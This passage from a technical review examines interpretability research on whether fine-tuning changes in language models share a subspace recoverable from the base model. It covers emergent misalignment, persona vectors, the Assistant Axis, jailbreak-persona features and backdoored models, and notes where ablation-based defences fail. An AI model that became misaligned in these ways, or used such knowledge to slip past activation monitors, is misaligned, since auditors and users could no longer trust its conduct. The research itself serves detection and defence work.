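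A model of width three shows how this can happen. Suppose adapter P writes (1, 0, 0) and adapter Q writes (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular. A later layer of the base model adds three times the sum of the first two coordinates to the third. After that layer, the activation differences are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Removing the third coordinate at this point would eliminate most of both differences, but removing it from the adapters' outputs would have no effect because neither adapter writes to it.

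More generally, let J be the matrix of derivatives of a later activation with respect to an earlier one. Two small written directions b₁ and b₂ have about the same later effect if

J(b₁ − b₂) ≈ 0

If J strengthens a few directions and shrinks the rest, many unrelated updates will produce similar activation differences. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, the differences did become more similar in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40, well below the value of 1 for identical directions.

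Haseeb and Tahir found that different updates may reach the same result through some of the same attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports datasets, then ranked 368 heads by how far each fine-tuned head moved the activation towards the misalignment direction when inserted into the base model. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. When they replaced the top five heads' contributions with those from the base model, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medical advice, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers left the rates at 34%, 55% and 43%.

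They also transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, this recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference between fixed answers. So the heads are partly interchangeable, though the test used only nine prompts and the fixed answers all came from the medical model.

Different directions can produce similar behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.086, yet they all changed the model's behaviour along the same axis, agency.

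The shared-subspace claim can therefore be true at one layer and false at another, so researchers have to state which layers they measured. Sharing in the later layers is useful to an auditor, who can monitor activations there, but less useful for finding or blocking the responsible change in the weights. It also does not mean that training found the same solution each time, because the base model's own layers may have mapped different solutions onto the same directions.

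### Where the convergence breaks down

The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of requests for advice and replies. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) extended the comparison to other formats. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content. For example, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns favourite music. The table gives the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

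| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

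The two medical datasets have the same content, so the 0.46 suggests that much of the direction reflects the format. Comparing two training runs on identical data would show how much of the drop is due to chance rather than format.

Removing another model's direction could also increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave 4.5% misaligned answers. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The experiment had no random direction for comparison, so the rise may not be specific to the code direction. Even so, a defence that relied on one universal misalignment direction would have made this model more misaligned.

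Low cosine similarities are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which every misaligned fine-tune shifts activations along one line, but they don't rule out a small shared subspace.

### Persona vectors

So far, each direction came from a fine-tuned model. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait that researchers obtain by prompting alone. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it requires only a description of the trait in words. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions not to, and the persona vector is the difference between the averages:

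v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this recipe to 53 traits, averaging over the tokens of each response.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that if the constant shift in activations from fine-tuning lies along v, it has exactly the same effect as steering with v. Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict how fine-tuning changes a model's traits, and can be used to strengthen or weaken those traits. They also found that undesirable traits tend to change together, which could result from a shared direction or from training data that shows several bad traits at once.

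A persona vector can predict a trait while capturing only part of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by (3, 4) and the persona vector is (1, 0). Across many fine-tunes, the shift's first coordinate might predict the trait perfectly, but in this one the persona vector captures only 9/25 of the shift's squared length. An auditor who wants to use persona vectors as a basis needs to know this share as well as the correlation with the trait.

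Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to their training data in the base model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. In a separate comparison on four models, the correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 when a prompt told the unmodified model to be evil. A persona vector extracted by prompting may therefore miss the part of fine-tuning's effect that depends on the training data.

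Studies with sparse autoencoders found that the change involves several features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthens features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakens features for safety and the assistant's identity. Although fine-tuning changes many features, steering a single one was enough to make aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

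### The Assistant Axis

To count the dimensions that personas occupy, researchers need many personas. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

1. Write five system prompts for each role and combine them with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role.
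2. Have a language model judge whether each answer fully plays the role, partly plays it or doesn't play it, and discard the last group.
3. Average the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.
4. Subtract the average vector and apply PCA.

Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. With independent vectors, it would have taken more than 200, so the space of personas is low-dimensional. It is also similar across models. The first component has roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

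The model's default assistant persona lies near one extreme of this component. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default persona's average activation minus the average over the fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Steering models towards the assistant end made them more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful persona, and steering them away made them more likely to claim a human or mystical identity.

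Lu and colleagues ran the pre-trained version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, on the instruction-tuned version's answers and found nearly identical components in both versions. This suggests that the main differences between personas exist before post-training.

These results are the best evidence for a small basis of character traits, but the remaining 30% of the variance may contain what distinguishes one role from similar ones, which an auditor might need. In addition, all the personas came from prompts, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning moves models within this space. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* partly links fine-tuning to this space, reporting that a subspace for reckless personas overlapped the Assistant Axis with an average cosine of 0.57.

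### Tests on many fine-tuned models

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to the required test. It applies PCA to the activation shifts from 48 fine-tuning measurements across four models. The first component explained 37–78% of the variance, depending on the model, and the first five explained 97–99.5%. This concentration of variance was 24 to 54 percentage points higher than in matched nulls.

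These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. If the 48 measurements divide evenly among the four models, each PCA has only 12 vectors and at most 11 components, so five components are nearly half the total. Measurements from the same training run would also resemble one another regardless of the concept. Because the study is about emergent misalignment, its datasets probably cover too few concepts to show that unrelated concepts share a subspace.

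A dominant first component may also reflect something the procedure adds to every direction. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for six properties by changing the prompt. The average activation differences looked almost one-dimensional, mostly because they all contained a signal that the prompt had changed. Classifiers trained to detect each property separately found nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. This objection applies less to Lu and colleagues' first component, because every role had its own prompt and subtracting the average removes what all roles share.

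Fine-tuning can give models a shared direction that is unrelated to the concepts they learn. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show 24 traits, one at a time, and measured how each run changed the other traits. Some changes, which they call drift, didn't depend on the trait being trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model back towards its pre-trained version. A hundred fine-tunes that all undid some of the instruction tuning would share a direction even if they had nothing else in common.

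Hunter and colleagues also examined which traits change together. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variance in behaviour. This is weak support for a small basis, because the other half is unexplained and behaviour can cluster without common directions, as in the study of agency. The pattern also depended on the training method. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its side effects in the other models, but only 0.42 with the side effects of reinforcement learning in the same model. If both methods used the same basis, they must have combined its directions differently.

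For a stronger test, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on dozens of unrelated traits in several data formats, and others on a neutral version of each dataset. Subtracting the neutral model's activation shift from the trait model's would remove the drift and the effect of the format. Researchers could then hold out each trait in turn and measure how much of its remaining shift lies in the subspace found from the other traits.

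### The safety-subspace study

Some defences assume that a model's safety training occupies a subspace, and that protecting this subspace during later fine-tuning would keep the model safe. The main negative result comes from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

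They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used SVD to find the strongest directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight update within those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, this should preserve the effect of the harmful training much better than that of the math training.

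The table shows results for the strongest 25% of directions, converted from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores. Each figure is the share of fine-tuning's effect that remained. The control uses the same number of directions, chosen at random from the same SVD.

| Model | Mathematics, strongest | Mathematics, random | Harmfulness, strongest | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
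| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In four of the five models, the strongest directions preserved more of both effects than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are influential in general and not specific to safety. The advantage over random directions was clearly larger for harmfulness than for mathematics in the 3B and both 7B models. This is at most a hint that the directions are specific to safety, because some of the mathematics percentages are based on accuracy differences of one or two points.

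A more realistic experiment used a training mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. The finding held when the method was applied to individual layers, and for a model whose safety training used another algorithm.

They next asked whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. For two updates whose strongest directions form the orthonormal bases Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ directions, they measured

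overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces, it averages the larger of their dimensions, k₁ and k₂, divided by the width. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. A safety subspace should have made it overlap most with the alignment update, because alignment and harmful training both change safety, in opposite directions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the harmful and mathematics updates start from the same aligned model and use the same training recipe, while the alignment update starts from the base model.

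Finally, they collected activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one mathematical and two harmful. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematical one. This test can easily miss a concept that occupies only a few dimensions. If the activations from two sets of prompts each occupy 100 dimensions and share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 99%, but the one remaining dimension could determine whether the model refuses.

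Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety and survives further training. Their evidence is good, at least for subspaces derived from alignment updates. It is weaker for small subspaces, because a subspace with 25% of the directions in Qwen2.5 1.5B has 384 dimensions.

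The overlap between mathematics and harmful advice is also consistent with the shared-subspace claim. If learned concepts are mixtures of a few common directions, the two should share some of those directions. But the overlap doesn't establish a common basis, since the shared directions may simply be those in which any change to the weights has a large effect.

### Whether safety is one concept

"Safety" may be too broad a label for this search. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions, be honest and write in a certain style. A subspace derived from all these behaviors would affect performance on mathematics even if refusal alone had its own direction. Ponkshe and colleagues addressed this by also training base models only on safe answers, and got similar results. But training on those answers still teaches the model to respond to questions,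 and the answers cover many kinds of harm.

Behavioural results give more reason for doubt. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, but that the demon role led to more harmful answers. Hunter and colleagues found that training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. So a model can become less safe by becoming more obliging rather than by acquiring a malicious persona. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accordingly measures eight misaligned behaviours separately.

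A search that fails to find a safety subspace could therefore still find a direction for each of these behaviours. A search should start with behaviours narrow enough for a single test to measure, and combine them only if their directions overlap.

### What a selectivity test requires

A direction is selective if removing it weakens the target behaviour much more than other behaviours. Showing this requires reporting the effect on other behaviours as well as the target, because an intervention that reduces misaligned answers from 40% to 10% might do so by making the model incapable of giving advice at all.

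The choice of comparison directions matters as much as the choice of behaviours. Ponkshe and colleagues' strongest directions preserved harmfulness better than random ones did, and without the mathematics results they would have looked like a safety subspace. Random directions are therefore too weak a control on their own, and the comparison should also include equally influential directions that belong to another concept. If removing the misalignment direction leaves flattery intact, and removing the flattery direction leaves misalignment intact, general damage can't explain either result.

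The training data needs controls too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and reports capability, coherence and refusal along with misalignment. Answer length can also matter. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a realigned model in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but this resistance disappeared once the aligned and misaligned answers had similar lengths.

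Each behaviour needs a measurement that can change independently of the others. When *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* kept its persona subspace out of the activations during training, misalignment disappeared, but so did the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn. Both measurements came from the same alignment score, so the experiment couldn't show whether the intervention blocked only the misalignment.

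A more direct test in the same work took a direction for misalignment, removed the part that overlapped with the ability to portray a bad author on request, and ablated the rest. Selectivity was the standardised drop in misalignment minus the standardised drop in that ability. It was −0.23, with an interval that included zero, so there was no sign that one could remove the misalignment and keep the ability. But the test had limited power and could have missed a modest difference.

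If the concepts share a basis, each basis direction should contribute to many of them, and removing one direction should weaken every concept roughly in proportion to how much of that direction it contains. Researchers can estimate these proportions from the activation differences before removing the direction, then check whether the behaviours weaken accordingly.

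## Whether the subspace can be found in the base model beforehand

Researchers found most of the reported shared directions in models that had already been fine-tuned. The recoverability claim requires a method that can identify, from the base model alone, the directions that later fine-tunes will use. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are obvious candidates, since researchers obtain them by prompting alone. Other candidates are the directions along which the base model's activations vary most, the entries of an SAE dictionary, and the output vectors of single neurons.

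### The held-out basis test

A convincing test fixes the basis before anyone knows which concepts the model will learn:

1. Choose a layer, a size k and a rule that extracts k directions from the base model alone, then record the directions.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the directions choose the concepts to teach, from several unrelated families.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on each concept and collect the activation differences F(x) on new inputs.
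4. Compute the share of the differences' energy that lies in the basis.
5. Run the base model with only this captured part added to its activations, and measure what fraction of the fine-tuned model's gain it produces.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with matched random bases, and with a basis of size k taken from the other fine-tunes.

If the columns of a matrix Q are the k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the share in step 4 is

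captured share = average of ‖QᵀF(x)‖² / average of ‖F(x)‖²

Almost any sensible basis will capture the effects of fine-tuning better than directions drawn uniformly at random, because a model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and any change to the weights tends to shift activations along those high-variance directions. A fairer baseline uses random directions that account for as much of the base model's activation variance as the candidate basis does. Random weight updates with the same size and spectrum as the real ones are a useful second control. If the basis captures their effects about as well as it captures those of real fine-tuning, it contains almost nothing specific to learned concepts.

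The basis from the other fine-tunes shows how well any basis of that size could have done. One can combine the three shares into a single score:

recovered fraction = (candidate − null) / (basis from other fine-tunes − null)

Suppose the candidate captures 30% of a new concept, the matched null 20%, and the basis from other fine-tunes 80%. The recovered fraction is (30 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 17%, so a shared subspace exists but the search in the base model mostly missed it. If the basis from other fine-tunes also captured only 20%, the same as the null, there would have been no shared subspace to find.

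The experiments below each carry out part of this test, usually with a basis chosen by someone who already knew the concept.

### What base models hold

Some of a base model's knowledge is represented compactly. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied how four Llama and Qwen models represent hierarchies, such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia, in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level in each domain, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the lower term's activation to the higher term's. Running the map backwards gave a direction for each higher term, such as "part of Japan".

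Within one domain, a basis from some concepts does extend to others, because the method could produce directions for terms that were not used to fit the map. In the location domain, Sakata and colleagues fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right higher term in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the domain. They also edited the activations, for example by subtracting the direction for France from "Paris" and adding the one for Germany, which made the model prefer the new answer in 35% to 67% of cases.

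The maps worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, in models roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions wide. But the subspaces were largely domain-specific. A map from one domain still recovered the hierarchy in another fairly well, but edits based on it were much less effective, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. If the five domains used entirely separate 200-dimensional subspaces, they would fill 1,000 dimensions, about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's width. The real total is lower because the subspaces overlap somewhat, but it is still large.

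Sakata and colleagues found that the concept directions form similarly shaped arrangements in all five domains. This doesn't help much to locate the subspace in the base model, because two arrangements can have the same shape but lie in different parts of the activation space.

All of this concerns facts that the models already knew. One could test whether it extends to concepts learned in fine-tuning by teaching a model about fictional cities and, separately, fictional animals. If the location subspace captured more of the change from the cities than the organism subspace did, and the reverse held for the animals, investigators who knew the domain could use the base model to predict roughly where the change would lie.

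### A backtracking direction that acts only after training

Every direction in a fine-tuned model's activation space also exists in the base model's, so the claim that the base model "already has" a direction needs a more exact meaning. It could mean that the base model's activations vary meaningfully along the direction, or that the base model's later layers respond to it. Reasoning training provides a case in which only one of these is true.

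Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned version that reasons at length before answering. The reasoning model often backtracks, dropping one line of thought to try another, typically with a word such as "wait". Ward and colleagues collected 300 of its reasoning texts and had GPT-4o mark the places where it backtracked. They ran the base model on the same texts, averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before those places, and subtracted its overall average activation.

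Adding the base-model vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model output "wait" or "hmm" much more often. It worked about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning model's activations, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base-model vector doesn't directly raise the score of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

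The finding supports reuse, but an auditor could not have made it before fine-tuning, because computing the vector required texts that the reasoning model had written, with its backtracking marked. Some of the similarity between the two vectors is also expected, because one model is a fine-tune of the other and both were given the same text. Both vectors would reflect whatever is typical of text shortly before a change of mind, such as expressions of doubt.

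The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active in much of the reasoning text, including places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. They studied only one reasoning model. Random noise also raised the rate of "wait", though less than the vector did. In a blind version of the experiment, researchers would list candidate directions before the reasoning training, then count how many gained an effect on behaviour and check whether any of them affected backtracking.

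### Reusing neurons and weight components

A base model's neurons provide a basis that can be read from its weights. Each neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They studied models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits acquired by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pre-training, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

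Using all of a layer's neurons always satisfies the captured-share test. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and a width of 4,096, so the neurons' output vectors can express any change. Neurons are a useful basis only if each new concept needs few of them and an investigator can tell in advance which ones. Shone and Dunlap identified the relevant neurons by comparing the models after fine-tuning, so their result is stronger evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons than that those neurons can be found beforehand.

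Parameter decomposition rewrites each weight matrix of a trained model as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. It optimises the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Fine-tuning can then reuse existing pieces by changing how strongly they act. In a model with 67 million parameters, training the strength of a single piece on about four tokens of German reduced the model's prediction of German text to chance, with little harm to its prediction of English. LoRA adapters needed about 32 tokens to do the same.

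The single-piece edit also left French and Spanish almost intact, although the training objective explicitly protected only English. LoRA adapters usually damaged both. The edit did harm Italian, apparently because the piece also responds to Italian, although its automatically generated label listed only German.

The basis from the base model did well here, but this is a favourable case for it. Someone had to know that the target was German to choose the piece, and producing the label had already used a lot of German text. Removing an ability is also easier than adding one. Rescaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model's existing pieces do, but it can't create a piece that the base model lacks. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction, so the success of the edit doesn't mean that gradient descent would have changed the same piece.

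### New singular directions

LoRA sometimes adds directions to a weight matrix that are not close to any single singular vector (main axis) of the base model's matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) applied SVD to whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning and compared the singular vectors. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold.

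In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared among the ten strongest directions of matrices trained with LoRA, at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 when the task was mathematics. A likely reason is that a low-rank adapter puts its whole change into a few directions, where a strong enough change adds a new axis, while a change spread over many directions only tilts the existing axes slightly. Full fine-tuning learned the same kinds of task with almost no intruder dimensions, so they are better evidence of how LoRA changes a matrix than of what learning a concept requires.

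Even an intruder dimension lies within the span of the base matrix's singular vectors, because the full set of singular vectors of a square matrix spans the whole space. In a matrix of width 4,096, a vector made of equal parts of all 4,096 singular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out this property of high-dimensional spaces. Their result therefore rules out one specific approach, which is to take a few of the base matrix's strongest singular vectors and expect a LoRA update to stay close to them. Morris and colleagues succeeded using such directions, but unrestricted LoRA won't necessarily stay close to them.

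Some of what fine-tuning adds to the weights may not be part of the learned concept. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of intruder dimensions, the models got much better at predicting text like that in pre-training, while their scores on the learned task barely fell. Much of the effect of these directions was therefore to make the models forget what they had learned in pre-training. A base-model basis could miss these directions and still capture the concept.

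### Whether adapter features match base-model features

If fine-tuning mostly mixes existing features, an SAE dictionary from the base model should describe the change. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B with adapters of rank 4 to 32, all trained on general instructions. For each adapter and each of six layers, Prasanth K trained a new SAE on the activation differences. The new dictionary and the base model's each have 16,384 directions in a space of width 3,584. On average, a new direction's closest match in the base dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.071. Prasanth K compared this with the value of about 0 expected for random vectors and called the alignment weak but above chance.

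Zero is the right expectation for one random pair, but here each new direction had 16,384 chances to find a match. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of

1/√3,584 ≈ 0.0167

The largest of 16,384 such values averages 0.067, about four standard deviations above zero, and its median is about 0.066. Prasanth K reports medians of 0.066 to 0.067, so a typical direction from the adapter's dictionary is about as close to its nearest base feature as a random direction would be.

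The loss of even the weak alignment could mean that the features are new, but a dictionary that had learned very little would give the same result. SAE directions usually start as random vectors, and the training target was only 20 to 50 active directions per token, so many of the 16,384 may have stayed close to their starting values. Two SAEs trained separately on the same base-model activations would provide the missing baseline, and Prasanth K names this comparison as a priority for further work.

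Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the directions in each dictionary, or roughly 40 to 100, did match a base feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.3. Random directions would almost never reach 0.3, which is about 18 standard deviations from zero. If the adapter relies mostly on the matching directions, most of its effect could come from features the base model already has, even though nearly all of its dictionary looks new. Weighting each direction by the energy it contributes would show whether this is the case.

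Prasanth K also compared the subspaces formed by the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary. The angles between them averaged 74 degrees. The average for two random subspaces of that size is about 77 degrees, so the dictionaries' subspaces are slightly closer than chance.

The remaining evidence is that the base-model SAE could not reconstruct the activation differences. Its error was larger than the differences, so predicting zero every time would have been more accurate. However, the SAE was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and it is not linear. Suppose it registers a feature only when the feature's strength exceeds 2. If fine-tuning raises the strength from 5 to 6, the SAE registers the feature in both models but not in the difference, which is only 1. It can therefore fail on differences made entirely of base-model features. In any case, the adapters gave the same outputs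 as the base model on Prasanth K's test prompts, so there was no learned behaviour to link to any of these directions.

### Large changes in SAE codes

Encoding the whole activations of both models avoids the problem with differences. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this for Gemma 3 1B after full fine-tuning on four tasks, using an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning. The SAE's code for an activation is the list of strengths it assigns to its dictionary directions. After 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with their original values, while the codes had a similarity of 0.56. The pattern was similar but less extreme for mathematics and for refusals of harmful requests. Chopra takes this as evidence of extensive changes that are hard to see in the raw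 activations.

The contrast arises partly because a large constant raises cosine similarity. If an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. If an SAE accounts for the constant 10 with a fixed offset and encodes only the other two numbers, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0, although the change is the same size. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of the new activation at right angles to the old one is 29% as long as the part along it. Thresholds in the SAE can enlarge the contrast further by switching weak features on or off. Adding a random vector as long as the observed change to the base model's activations would show how much the codes shift under any change of that size.

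A large shift in the codes is compatible with the recoverability claim. The codes are written in the base model's dictionary, so a shift may mean that fine-tuning has mixed existing features in new proportions, as the shared-basis view predicts. The codes can also shift widely when the change in activations is simple. At layer 7, a single direction explained 68% to 89% of the variance in Chopra's activation differences, depending on the task. Evidence against the claim would have to come from the dictionary's reconstruction error, which measures what the dictionary cannot express. That error would have to rise more on the fine-tuned model's activations than it does for random changes of equal size.

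### A subspace that moves during training

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko come closer to the held-out test because they measure subspaces before training and compare them with the weight change that training then makes. That change restores a task the model has lost, so the checkpoint that has lost the task serves as the base model.

To find what they call a task plane, they computed the gradient of the task's error on many small batches and kept the directions where these gradients were concentrated. This search uses the task's own training data, which gives it an advantage over an auditor's search. They then measured how much of the update lay in the plane, how much random search within it could improve performance on the task, and how well gradient descent did when confined to it. The table gives averages over six runs with LoRA adapters on two GPT-2 models. Gains are in percentage points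 and are comparable only within a column, because the two columns of gains come from different procedures.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Share of the update | Gain from random search | Gain from confined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task plane before the forgetting | – | 2% | – | 0.9 |
| Task plane at the start of retraining | 16 | 15% | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| First 10 steps of retraining | 10 | 77% | 16.5 | 1.2 |
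| All steps of retraining | 16 | 100% | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Random, same size | 16 | 0% | – | 0.0 |
| No restriction | all | 100% | – | 6.0 |

The task plane at the start of retraining contained far more of the update than a random subspace, which contained almost none. So the starting checkpoint holds some information about the direction of the update. But 85% of the update lay outside the plane, even though Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko knew the task and had its data.

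Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tracked how the subspace moved in a transformer with about half a million parameters that had learned to copy, reverse, sort and add digits. At any one moment, each task's gradients were concentrated in two to eight directions. The subspaces of different tasks overlapped by 0.11 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.00006 for random subspaces. But the subspace rotated as the model was retrained on a task it had forgotten. After 100 steps, its overlap with the starting subspace had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. Unrestricted retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten task to 30%, compared with 10% when retraining was confined to the starting subspace and 7% when it was confined to the subspace from before the model forgot the task.

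A small example explains why the starting gradient is not enough. Suppose a model has two weights, the error curves ten times as steeply along the first as along the second, and the first gradient is (1, 1). Training soon finishes with the first weight and goes on moving the second, so the complete update points along (1, 10). The starting direction (1, 1) contains 121/202 of its squared length, or 60%. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove the general version for an error surface with constant curvature. If H is the matrix of second derivatives and g the first gradient, the update after T steps is a combination of

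g, Hg, H²g, …, Hᵀ⁻¹g

where the last exponent is T − 1. Each step can therefore bring in a direction that the earlier ones did not contain. A fixed subspace holds the whole update only if multiplying by H never leads out of it.

The formula suggests that the first few of these vectors, computed at the starting point, could predict the path. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tried this with g, Hg, H²g and H³g, but the four vectors captured only about 11% of the LoRA update. The curvature of a real network changes as the weights move, so a calculation made at the start becomes less accurate.

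On the LoRA adapters, however, gradient descent confined to the task plane from the start of retraining gained 5.2 points, nearly as much as the 6.0 it gained without restriction. The plane thus seems to contain a good solution, though not the one that ordinary training reaches. Oddly, training confined to the trajectory subspace gained only 1.2 points, even though that subspace contains the whole update. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko regard the method as erratic and draw no geometric conclusions from it. If the task-plane result held up, it would support training inside a basis chosen beforehand, as in parameter decomposition, but it would not help an auditor predict what an unrestricted fine-tune will change.

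The adapter results come from only two pairs of tasks and involve relearning something the model once knew. A new concept might be harder to predict than a forgotten one. In larger models, it is uncertain whether the gradients are even low-dimensional. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gradients occupied fewer dimensions than random vectors put through the same analysis, but for the 7-billion-parameter model they occupied about the same number.

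### Before training and after the first steps

The first ten steps of retraining captured 77% of the LoRA update, and the first twenty captured about 90%. Even if all 50 steps had been equally long and at right angles to one another, the first ten would have captured 20%. They captured more than that because the early steps were longer or because later steps mostly repeated their directions.

In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (ACL 2023), Zhang, Liu and Shao recorded the weights during fine-tuning, extracted a small subspace for each task from this record, and showed that a model could learn the task inside it. This method can't find the subspace beforehand, because it has to fine-tune the model first.

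The claim that the subspace can be recovered once training has begun is therefore much weaker than the claim that it can be recovered from the base model, and it is useful to different people. A developer who runs the training could record the first steps, see which directions they use and stop if one looks dangerous. An auditor who receives a finished model gains nothing from the first steps, because the complete update is already available. Someone who hopes to list the directions for all future fine-tunes gains little, since the first ten steps of one run describe only that run. Early steps would be evidence for a shared basis if those from many fine-tunes together spanned a subspace containing most of the update from a held-out fine-tune.

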